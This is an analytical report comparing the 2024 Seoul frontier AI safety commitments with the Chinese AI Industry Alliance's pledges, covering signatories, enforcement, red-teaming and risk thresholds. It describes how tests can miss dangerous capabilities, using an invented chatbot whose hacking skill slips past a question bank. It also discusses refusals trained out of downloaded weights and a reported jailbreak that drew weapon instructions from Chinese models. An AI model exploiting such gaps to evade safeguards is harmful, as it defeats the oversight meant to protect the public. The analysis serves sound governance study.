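# What Chinese AI Companies Promised in the 2024 Seoul and Industry Alliance Safety Commitments

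## The two pledges, their signatories and their force

In 2024 Chinese AI companies signed two sets of voluntary safety promises. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, came out of an international summit in Seoul in May. Their only Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI (called Z.ai since 2025), the Beijing developer of the GLM language models. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, or alliance commitments, came in December from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Zhipu signed these too, along with 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent.

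In both texts, companies promise to test their models, put someone in charge of safety and tell the public what a model can and cannot do. Neither text sets a penalty for companies that break their promises. Only the Seoul text includes a promise to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot control, while the alliance text is the only one to cover data and infrastructure in any detail.

### Seoul, May 2024

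Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first such summit, at Bletchley Park in England. On the opening day the two governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It also lists Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese company, Zhipu.

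The British government drew attention to the Chinese signatory, Zhipu. Its press release of that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), includes a statement from the company's chief executive, Peng Zhang. Zhang wrote of a responsibility to ensure safety on the way to artificial general intelligence, and of aligning AI systems with human values and ethical standards. Zhang did not mention risk limits or publishing a safety framework, the two most demanding commitments Zhipu had just made.

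Zhipu made its promise at a summit where its own government declined to join the parallel declaration for states. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, records that China had signed the equivalent declaration at Bletchley and would sign the one in Paris the following February.

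It is not entirely clear why only one Chinese company signed. Singer, who works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers approached other Chinese companies before the summit. He warns against reading the absences as lack of interest, but does not name the companies or give their reasons.

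Two more Chinese developers, the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The British government added them to the list on 7 February 2025, along with the American chip designer Nvidia and the American start-up Magic, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. Signatories had promised to publish a safety framework (a document on how they would assess and limit severe risks) by the next summit, which opened in Paris only three days after the update. None of the three Chinese companies had published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

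### The alliance and the ministry behind it

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is only partly a trade association. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, traced its founding in October 2017 to a group of institutions under the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. They counted 567 named members as of March 2020, of which 511 were companies. But state-owned enterprises and government members made up nearly half of the alliance's vice-chairs. The alliance also ran competitions whose winners received public subsidies. Luong and Arnold concluded that where the priorities of the central government and the industry diverge, the alliance's activities probably reflect the government's more.

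The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs the alliance day to day, and its president is also AIIA's secretary-general. Apart from the pledges, CAICT has influence over developers because it tests and certifies their products. By March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do work similar to the British and American AI safety institutes. Experts consulted for the survey said companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps to sell a model.

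The 17 companies endorsed the alliance commitments on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Concordia, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, is closely involved with the subject, having collected examples of good safety practice with CAICT earlier in 2024.

### Who signed which

The English list of signatories in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) uses registered company names, some of them translated literally, so a reader could easily miss the best-known firms. "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu Technology" is MiniMax, and "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology" is 01.AI. "Beijing Volcano Engine Technology" is the cloud-computing arm of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and no clause addresses whether the subsidiary's signature also covers ByteDance.

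Under their familiar names, the signatories are:

- the technology giants Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), Huawei and Tencent
- the language-model start-ups 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- the older AI specialists 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- the security company 360
- two state-owned telecoms groups, China Mobile and China Telecom, the second through its AI subsidiary

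Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only Chinese companies on both lists. The other 14, which include the developers with the most money and users, signed only the alliance's commitments. One of them is DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model set off a worldwide debate about Chinese AI.

Some well-known developers are on neither list. The most prominent is Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models, which Singer says released a reasoning model to rival OpenAI's o1, as DeepSeek did. Baichuan is also missing, although CAICT had tested one of its models in an early round of safety tests. The alliance list covers only the "first companies" to sign, so companies missing from it had not signed by December 2024 but may have signed later.

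### How the texts are built

| | Seoul commitments | Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May 2024 | 24 December 2024 |
| Behind the text | Governments of the UK and South Korea | AIIA, with CAICT as its secretariat |
| First signatories | 16, one of them Chinese | 17, all Chinese |
| Opening | List of eight best practices | Preamble on industry self-regulation |
| Main part | Outcome 1, managing risk (paragraphs I–V); Outcome 2, accountability (VI); Outcome 3, transparency (VII–VIII) | Six commitments: safety teams and risk management (I), testing (II), data (III), infrastructure (IV), transparency (V), frontier research (VI) |
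| AI covered | Frontier AI only | AI models in general, with extra tests for large ones |
| Deadline in the text | Safety framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |

One part of the Seoul text lists best practices, each a phrase or a sentence long, on topics such as red-teaming, cybersecurity and labels for AI-generated content. The other part, the numbered paragraphs, sets out a procedure. A company assesses the risks of a model, sets a threshold beyond which a severe risk counts as intolerable, decides how to stay below it, and specifies in advance what it will do if it cannot. The six alliance commitments each cover a different area of a company's work rather than a step in a procedure, and a company could in principle carry out one without the others.

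In July 2025 CAICT and its partners released a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, which added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation.

Four terms recur in both texts or in discussion of them.

The Seoul text applies only to frontier AI, which it defines as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the best models improve. Read literally, the text places no obligations on a company for a new model that trails the leaders, and no clause specifies who decides whether a model qualifies. This gap matters for the Chinese signatories because they have often been behind their American rivals.

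Both texts include **red-teaming**, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon.

**Open weights** are model parameters that a developer releases for anyone to download, run and modify. Many Chinese developers publish their models this way. The alliance text has a clause on safety measures for open-source releases. The Seoul text mentions weights only in connection with protecting private ones from theft.

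In most of the alliance text, the word translated as "safety" or "security" is *anquan* (安全), which covers both. An English reader may take "safety" to mean preventing harm by an AI system and "security" to mean protecting the system from attackers, but the Chinese context does not always show which is meant. Translations vary. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of an earlier AIIA pledge uses "secure/safe". The English title of the December 2024 commitments has "Safety" where the July 2025 title has "Security and Safety", though the Chinese word is the same in both. Arguments based on the alliance's choice of one English word over the other are therefore weak.

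### Promises without penalties

The Seoul text itself calls the commitments voluntary. Signatories "undertake" to act in line with it, and no court, regulator or treaty body is assigned to check that they do. They may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. A company that drops a practice without doing so has therefore broken its commitment, even if the change itself was allowed.

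Britain and South Korea announced the promises, but neither has authority over a company in Beijing. Signatories are to take input on risk limits, where appropriate, from their "home governments", defined by where the companies are headquartered. They are also to share details too sensitive for the public with those governments, where appropriate. Zhipu's home government is China's, so Chinese authorities have the best claim to see those details.

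The preamble to the alliance commitments also describes them as a matter of "self-discipline", with signatories accepting the oversight of "all stakeholders". Concordia AI notes the lack of binding enforcement. It also reports that CAICT asked signatories to explain by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out the promises, including details of the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluation. CAICT wanted this information to compile best practices, not to audit the companies. Still, a Chinese AI company cannot comfortably ignore a request from CAICT, because CAICT grades its models, helps to write the standards it will have to meet and reports to a ministry with power over its industry. Singer similarly writes that the ministry's backing gives the promises "particular weight".

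The Seoul commitments are more exact, so an outsider can more easily tell whether a company has broken them, but nobody with power over Zhipu has taken responsibility for them. The alliance commitments are backed by an institution with influence over every signatory, but they give it far less to hold the companies to.

### Did the alliance copy Seoul?

Singer argues that the Seoul text "directly inspired" the Chinese one, citing wording that he calls "sometimes identical". Both texts are framed as self-regulation and include red-teaming, disclosure of what models can and cannot do, internal structures responsible for safety, and research on the risks of large models. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) also write in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the alliance commitments "closely mirror" those from Seoul.

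Comparing the two texts supports much of this. In Seoul the companies agreed to report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate domains of use; in the alliance text they agree to give clear information on capabilities, "applicable fields, and limitations". The last of Seoul's best practices is using AI to help with the world's greatest challenges, and the alliance's sixth commitment ends with society's most pressing challenges. Such similar passages are unlikely to have been drafted independently.

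But most of these parallels lie in Seoul's list of best practices, and the items on that list were not new in May 2024. According to the British press release, the Seoul commitments drew on promises that American companies had made to the Biden administration, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) already included red-teaming. CAICT had also been looking at the same material before Seoul. In March 2024, it and Concordia called for examples of good practice in frontier AI safety. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists the topics, which included red-teaming, security for model weights, vulnerability reporting, watermarks, research on risks, and policies that tie a company's safety measures to risk thresholds. The drafters in Beijing almost certainly knew the Seoul text, which one of their signatories had signed, but the wording doesn't show whether they worked from it or from the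 older sources that both drew on. Seoul added a procedure built around thresholds to the White House list, and the alliance text leaves that procedure out.

Singer also writes that Chinese institutions often launch a domestic version of an international idea shortly before China joins the international one, as when Beijing published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. In January 2025 he suggested that the alliance commitments might prepare the way for more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul text. Within two weeks MiniMax and 01.AI had signed it, but Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek had not.

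### Pledges that came before rules

According to the White House text, American companies intended their 2023 promises to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force. The alliance commitments contain no such sentence, but AIIA's history gives some reason to expect regulation to follow them.

The best account is by another Carnegie researcher, Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. In early 2019 the Cyberspace Administration asked AIIA to set up a committee on AI and online content, which CAICT led. For recommendation algorithms, which decide what a news or video app shows each user, the committee drafted a "self-discipline pledge" in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread "a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements, and by 2020 companies could obtain a certificate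 based on them. Binding rules followed, with a draft in August 2021 and a final version in force from March 2022. Among other things, they gave users the right to switch off recommendations and required companies to "actively transmit positive energy". The committee's work on deepfakes also preceded a regulation on synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023.

Singer cites this history as a sign that the 2024 commitments may foreshadow regulation, and writes that the alliance's recommendations "formed the foundation" of the earlier rules. Sheehan more cautiously calls the pledges, standards and certificates a "rough sketch" of where the rules were headed. He traces the rules themselves to the Communist Party's anger at Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose the news in place of editors. The authorities had suspended downloads of the app and extracted a public apology from its founder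 before AIIA wrote its pledge.

In June 2019 the alliance also published a general draft pledge for the whole AI industry, with 18 articles on subjects such as fairness, privacy and human control. This pledge is more like the 2024 commitments than the one on recommendation algorithms was, and Sheehan does not trace any particular regulation to it. The Cyberspace Administration commissioned the 2019 committee and went on to write the rules, whereas the 2024 commitments came through CAICT, which answers to the industry ministry. But Shi Lin, the CAICT director who ran the 2019 committee, has headed the alliance's safety and security committee since that committee was founded in September 2023.

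## Testing a model before release

The signatories of both texts promised red-teaming, and the two texts look most alike on testing. They differ on who does the testing, what the testers look for and what the company must do if they find it.

### The two testing clauses

The Seoul text published by the UK government lists "internal and external red-teaming" of frontier models "for severe and novel threats" among its best practices. Paragraph I adds a wider duty to assess risk: companies should consider what a model can do, where people will use it, how they might foreseeably misuse it and how well the safeguards work.

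Commitment II of the China AI Industry Alliance's pledge is only three sentences long. In the alliance's English version, companies promise that "dedicated simulation and red-teaming experts" will test models before release or update. For large models, the experts will prioritize general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.

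| | Seoul commitments | Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Company staff and outsiders | "Dedicated" experts, with no outsiders required |
| When | Before deployment and across the model's life; before and during training "as appropriate" | Before release or update |
| For what | "Severe and novel threats"; risks from foreseeable use and misuse | General abilities; performance in five named fields and others like them |
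| After a bad result | Compare the risk with a threshold, reduce it and, in the extreme, do not release | Nothing in the testing clause |

The Seoul list includes "external" testing without qualification, so a signatory that tests only with its own staff has not kept the promise. The text does not define "external", however, and a contractor whom the company chooses and pays might count. Under Paragraph I, which is looser, companies "should" consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example from independent evaluators, their home governments or bodies that those governments approve. Commitment II does not rule out outside testers, but a company can keep it without giving any outsider access to the model.

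The Seoul duty to assess risks can also begin earlier, before or during training. A model can do harm before its release if somebody steals it or if staff use it inside the company. The alliance text is more exact about updates. Developers often change a model while keeping its name, and Commitment II requires a test of each new version. Seoul signatories promise to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", which presumably covers updates but does not mention them.

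Neither text names a particular threat. The Seoul phrase "severe and novel" leaves each company to decide whether to worry about biological weapons, cyberattacks or something else. The American companies' 2023 pledge to the White House did name biology and cybersecurity among the areas for red-teaming. Testers following the Seoul phrase still know to look for severe harms that earlier technology did not make possible, while Commitment II lists abilities and industries but no kinds of harm.

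The texts differ most on what a company must do after a bad test result. Under the Seoul procedure, it may have to hold the model back. Commitment II has no such requirement, so a company could discover a serious danger, record it, release the model anyway and still comply. Commitment I does oblige companies to outline "processes and measures for risk identification and mitigation", so a signatory should have some procedure for dealing with what its testers find, but each company writes its own.

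### Safety and performance in the same test

The stated purpose of testing in Commitment II is to "enhance the performance, safety, and reliability" of models. Combining the three makes sense for the fields on the alliance's list. A medical chatbot that misreads a blood test performs badly and endangers the patient, and correcting the error fixes both problems. Invented facts are a common fault of this kind. CAICT, the alliance's secretariat, found them in more than 10 per cent of the output of the language models it tested, according to its report on how the industry should manage AI safety, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026).

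The combination works much less well for dangerous capabilities, where a high score is bad news. Strong reasoning about chemistry is useful to both a drug company and a poisoner. A team working to improve performance would naturally record it as a success, while a team looking for severe threats would be concerned and would want to know how easily a malicious user could exploit it.

Alliance signatories may still look for dangerous capabilities. The words "reasoning" and "decision-making" are broad enough to include them, and a conscientious company could read the clause that way. But a company that checked only whether its model gave accurate answers to doctors, teachers and lawyers would have a good case that it had kept its promise.

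### The official question bank

Commitment II does not explain how to carry out a test. Chinese regulators give detailed instructions in a national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but it supports the official procedure for registering AI services, so a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has good reason to follow it. It is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

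A provider has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and medium that its service supports, and update the bank at least once a month. The questions must cover 31 risks, which an appendix sorts into five groups. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others, which gives these totals:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
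|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering physical or mental health, defamation, invading privacy | 140 |
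| Failings in sensitive services such as medicine and finance | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, answers of no help to the user | 40 |

That makes 1,130 questions. The provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes.

Evaluators test a model by drawing at least 1,000 questions at random and reading the answers themselves. They also use keywords and text-classification software to check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions. The model passes if at least 90 per cent of its answers in each check are free of all 31 risks.

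Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, are used to test whether the model refuses the right questions. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. Questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups belong in the bank of questions to answer. A company therefore cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse all political questions, and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

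The last group of risks helps explain the odd mixture in Commitment II. Under the standard, a merely useless answer can count as a safety risk if the service deals with medicine, psychological counselling or finance. Chinese regulators, like the drafters of the alliance text, treat reliability as part of *anquan*.

The alliance promise is stricter than the standard on timing. Alliance signatories promised to test before an important update, whereas under the standard a provider needs a mechanism for repeating its own safety assessment after one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation of the standard in 2026, doubts that the authorities can enforce its more demanding parts in an industry where competition is so fierce and new models are so frequent.

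### How a dangerous model could pass

The question bank tests what a model says. An invented example may make clear how much this leaves out.

Suppose a Chinese company tests its chatbot, Heron, exactly as the standard prescribes. Evaluators read 1,000 answers and judge 960 of them clean, and the automatic check finds 970 clean. Heron refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse and only six of the 300 it should answer. It passes every test comfortably.

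Heron can also break into a company's computer network without human help if given ordinary programming tools. Nobody has noticed this because no question in the bank came with tools or a network to attack. A few questions did ask for malicious software, but Heron refused them, and the evaluators marked the refusals as clean. This told them that Heron refuses plain requests, but not what it could do for someone who disguised the request or who downloaded the model and trained the refusals out of it.

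To test for the dangerous capability, the testers would instead put Heron in a simulated network, give it tools, encourage it as much as they could, and measure how far it got. The standard allows this test but does not require it. If Heron were a frontier model and its maker had signed the Seoul text, the company would have promised to look for such threats. Under Commitment II, testers might well notice Heron's skill while examining its reasoning, but they could properly record it under performance.

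The standard partly overlaps with tests for catastrophic misuse. Instructions for making a bomb would presumably count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, so a thorough company would include requests for them in its question bank. Providers must also watch for malicious inputs and check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. These tests cover a model's answers and defences, but they do not measure how much damage the model could do if the defences failed.

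### Two readings of "red-teaming"

It is disputed whether Chinese companies promised the same kind of testing as their Western rivals. Singer counts red-teaming among the signs of "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the United States and China. He says companies promised in both texts to use it "to identify severe threats". This is accurate for the Seoul commitments, but the alliance text contains nothing close to that phrase, so Singer has read the aim of the Seoul commitments into it.

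The term "red-team" appears in the Chinese text of the commitments as well as the English, so it is not an artifact of translation. The July 2025 revision, *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), has the two texts side by side. It comes from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutes that represents the country in international discussions of AI safety. In the Chinese version of Commitment II, a professional simulation-testing team carries out 红队测试, literally "red-team testing". The English version differs from the December 2024 one in only a few words.

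Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks Singer has been misled by the shared vocabulary. He interprets the pledge's red-teaming as testing with the question bank in the national standard, and notes that violations of socialist core values come first among the 31 risks. He infers that the companies understand AI safety as a Party-led project that "puts political security first".

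Colville also reports that work on the standard had been under way since at least February 2024, so the companies knew of it when they signed in December, and that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to it. Colville further cites a set of sample questions that a body central to the drafting helped to write, and that was sold as a supplement to the standard. The questions show how broadly the political categories can be applied. In them, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and the democratisation of Taiwan comes under "undermining national unity".

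Colville also asked three chatbots, Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that the sample questions treat as a threat to national unity. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and answered with general statements about the government's care for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some and included praise for the government's own work. When asked about Taiwan, Zhipu's model answered that there was no democratisation process.

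These answers are good evidence that political requirements shape the models. Colville reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, which suggests that the line came from its training and not from a filter on the company's website. But he tried only a few questions, and the answers are weak evidence of what else the companies test, because a developer would have to make its model give politically acceptable answers about Taiwan even if it also red-teamed the model for biological weapons.

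The translated standard bears out most of what Colville reports about it, including the 2,000 questions, the monthly updates and the 31 risks. The list of drafting organisations contains ten signatories or their affiliates, and an eleventh if one counts a security subsidiary of China Telecom. Zhipu is not among them, and neither are Tencent, SenseTime or ByteDance's Volcano Engine. The list has 41 organisations in all, with no indication of who wrote what. Nor does it include CAICT, which drafted the alliance text. (One of the individual drafters is a Shi Lin, the name of the CAICT director who heads the alliance's safety committee, but the standard gives no affiliation.)

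Political content gets extra weight in the library of banned or suspect keywords that providers must keep. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. In the question bank, the two groups have the same minimum per risk, and discrimination has the larger total. The core-values group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which developers elsewhere test for too. Colville contrasts the bank with ordinary tests on subjects such as suicide and radicalisation, although "extremism" and harm to mental health are both on the list.

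Colville describes the question bank as "red-teaming", but the term does not appear in the translated standard. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, summarises an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan, who is on the list of drafters. Zhang said that China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". If so, a company that promised red-teaming in December 2024 promised something regulators had not asked for.

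### What the alliance's own secretariat means by it

CAICT wrote the pledge, so it is probably the best guide to what "red-teaming" means there. In its January 2026 report, CAICT describes red-teaming as simulated attack. Professional security teams take the attacker's point of view and plan ways to make a model leak information, ignore ethical rules or cross "red lines". They look especially for weaknesses that appear only over a long conversation, or when a user combines text with images. This is recognisably what Western companies mean by red-teaming, and it is very different from testing a model with 1,000 questions drawn from a bank. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile, which all signed the pledge, are among the organisations that CAICT thanks for helping with the report.

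CAICT gives Colville more support on what tests should look for. It uses the same term, "red lines", in its own safety benchmark to mean the limits of legal compliance. It lists tests for hidden abilities in chemistry and biology separately, as something to explore, and its examples of such work all come from Western organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the British group Apollo Research. In another report, from November 2025, CAICT compared Chinese and foreign safety tests in general. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT found that the methods overlap but that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values.

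Given that comparison, Singer may be right about the method and Colville about its usual targets. CAICT has also tested Chinese coding models for their usefulness in cyberattacks, however, so the division is not complete. Singer can also point to the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks, using evaluation software from the British government's AI safety institute. Elmgren, Singer and colleagues regard this as a significant step and note that China had previously done little on such risks. But the lab did not sign the alliance text in December 2024, and although its tests show what Chinese researchers can do, they are not evidence of what DeepSeek or Alibaba does before a release.

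### Evidence that would settle the matter

Asking more questions about Taiwan or Xinjiang would do little to show which reading is right, because the answers would be the same under both. Successful misuse of a chatbot is also ambiguous. In a later article for the China Media Project, Colville reports that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models gave him instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon after he used a well-known trick. The companies may never have tested for this, or they may have found the weakness in testing and released the models anyway, which Commitment II allows.

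The most direct evidence would be the red teams' working documents, especially the list of harms they look for and the results. In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of how they were carrying out the alliance commitments, including descriptions of their red-teaming methods. If those methods cover only the 31 risks, that would support Colville's reading. Singer's reading would be stronger if companies describe measuring what a model could contribute to a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and report results that an outsider could check.

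How companies test products that never go through Chinese registration would reveal even more about why they test. The standard covers services offered to the public, so a developer that only publishes open weights, or sells access only abroad, has much less need to meet it. A company that tests mainly to get its chatbot registered would have little reason to red-team such a model. One that shares the concerns behind the Seoul text would test it at least as hard as a registered product, since it cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. It would also be evidence of those concerns if a signatory delayed or changed a release because its testers had found a danger not on the regulators' list.

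## Setting risk limits and deciding whether to release

Testing a model protects people only if a bad result can change what the company does next. Paragraphs I to VI of the Seoul commitments set out what should happen after a bad result, including when a company must abandon the model. Commitment I, the nearest equivalent in the alliance text, requires companies to appoint people and write procedures, but lets the companies decide what to do about a dangerous model.

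### The Seoul procedure

In the UK government's text, Paragraphs I to IV follow roughly the order in which a company would make its decision:

1. Assess the risks of the model (Paragraph I).
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable (II).
3. Check whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if not, how close it is (II).
4. Choose measures to keep the risk below the threshold, such as changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights against theft (III).
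5. Judge the risk that remains, and go on developing or deploying the model only if that risk is below the threshold (IV).
6. If no measures can bring the risk below the threshold, do not develop or deploy the model at all (IV).

Under Paragraph V, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the preceding commitments and to keep checking that their safeguards are adequate. Under Paragraph VI, they must assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to this work.

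Paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", so a company has to set its limits before it sees the test results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year and a lot of money on a model will be tempted to accept almost any result. Step 3 is useful because a model's abilities can grow quickly between tests, and a company that knows it is near a limit can test more often or slow down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' safety frameworks differ in how often they test and in how large a buffer they leave between test results and thresholds. Stopping can mean pausing a model's development or deleting its weights.

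Step 6 covers development as well as deployment, so a company may have to abandon a model it never meant to release. How often that could happen depends on where the company sets its risk limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to stop work on any model that reaches its "critical" threshold and cannot be made safe. A model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios on the developer's list. If criminals could do the same damage with another tool, the model isn't critical, and the developer weighs the model's benefits against its risks.

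Seoul signatories set their own risk thresholds, test their own models and decide for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. They are also free to change their approach, and some Western signatories have since backed away from their promises to pause.

### What a threshold must come with

The Seoul text limits this freedom by putting conditions on the threshold. A company should explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. A note at the end adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to do so. A promise not to release a model that is too dangerous would therefore not be enough. It would be better to promise not to release a model that lets an untrained person break into a hospital's network, because that describes a situation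 and can be checked once the company adds a test and a pass mark.

Companies can define thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by where people will use the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains the difference between the first two. Organisations in other industries usually estimate the level of risk and compare it with a limit fixed beforehand, whereas some AI companies compare a model's capabilities with a capability limit. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking lowers the risk to the public but leaves the model as skilled as before, so it could help a company get back under a risk limit but not a pure capability limit.

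The "trusted actors" who should advise on thresholds include the home government, which for Zhipu is China's. The text does not specify which ministry should advise, and it does not give the government a veto. Chinese officials might want strict limits on a model that could attack Chinese networks. They might also want to add political dangers that the British hosts did not have in mind, and nothing in Paragraph II would prevent this. But they hardly need Paragraph II to influence Zhipu. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government can stop a Chinese company from releasing model weights whenever it wants, by law or by other means.

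Thresholds should also align with international agreements that the home government has joined. There was little to align with in May 2024, when governments were only starting to work on shared thresholds. At the end of the summit, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations would begin to develop them, including for AI help with building biological and chemical weapons. Zhipu would have to follow these thresholds only if China joined the agreement that set them.

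### Baselines that suit practical needs

Under Commitment I of the China AI Industry Alliance's text, each company appoints a leader responsible for AI safety and sets up a specialist team to assess risks. It manages risk throughout development and deployment and outlines how it will identify and mitigate risks. It also sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives".

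Commitment I is more specific about organisation than the Seoul text, which would let a company divide responsibility among several departments with nobody in overall charge. It also covers models that are less advanced than the leading ones.

The baselines are the closest thing in the alliance text to a limit on risk. CnAISDA's July 2025 revision, whose English version of this commitment is almost the same as the original, gives the Chinese wording. Companies are to set 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, literally "safety risk baselines that fit practical needs". "Realistic" is a rather loose translation. English readers may take it to mean that the baseline matches the true level of danger, but the Chinese phrase describes a baseline that suits somebody's needs, presumably the company's.

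The noun also matters, because 基线 (*jixian*), like "baseline" in English, usually means a minimum or a point of reference, whereas a threshold in the Seoul sense is a ceiling on risk. In computer security, for example, a baseline is the set of basic protections every system should have. A company could require each of its models to refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests, meet that baseline every time, and still release a model that does severe damage by complying with the other 5 per cent.

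On a more generous reading, the baseline for "safety risk" could be the highest level of risk that the company accepts. But the company would still not have to give reasons or examples, or make it possible to check whether a model had exceeded that level. The commitment also sets no specific consequence for exceeding it. Its last clause requires procedures and measures for responding to (应对) risks. A company could include a rule against release in those procedures, but no clause obliges it to.

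For open-source releases, the Chinese text requires 相应的 ("corresponding") measures. The word suggests measures matched to the release or its risks, but the company again decides what counts as a match.

### A release decision, worked through

Heron, the invented chatbot that passed the official question bank in spite of its talent for hacking, can also show how the two texts differ on release. Suppose that Heron is a frontier model and that its maker has signed both texts, as Zhipu did. This time, the company tests Heron on 100 simulated company networks. It has decided beforehand that nobody should be able to break into more than 20 of them with any version it releases. The results are as follows:

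| Version of Heron | Networks breached, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards switched off | 23 |
| Hosted on the company's servers, with safeguards | 6 |
| Downloaded weights, with refusals trained out | 23 |
| Downloaded weights, with extra training in hacking | 31 |

Under the Seoul text, the first result means that the company can't release Heron as it is, so it adds filters, checks its customers' identities and monitors their accounts. Testers who try hard to get round these safeguards breach only six networks, well under the limit, so the company may offer Heron as a hosted service. It has to keep checking the safeguards, because a new way to evade the filters could raise the number of breaches from six back towards 23. It must also guard the weights, since a thief would get the version without filters. If the safeguards had reduced the result only to 21, the company would have had to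 improve them or keep Heron off the market.

Under the alliance text, the company's safety leader would have the team assess Heron and follow the company's procedures. These may well lead to the same safeguards and release. But the company's baseline does not have to cover hacking. A company with a baseline of 20 could still release a version that scored 21, or raise the baseline to 25 on the grounds that its practical needs had changed.

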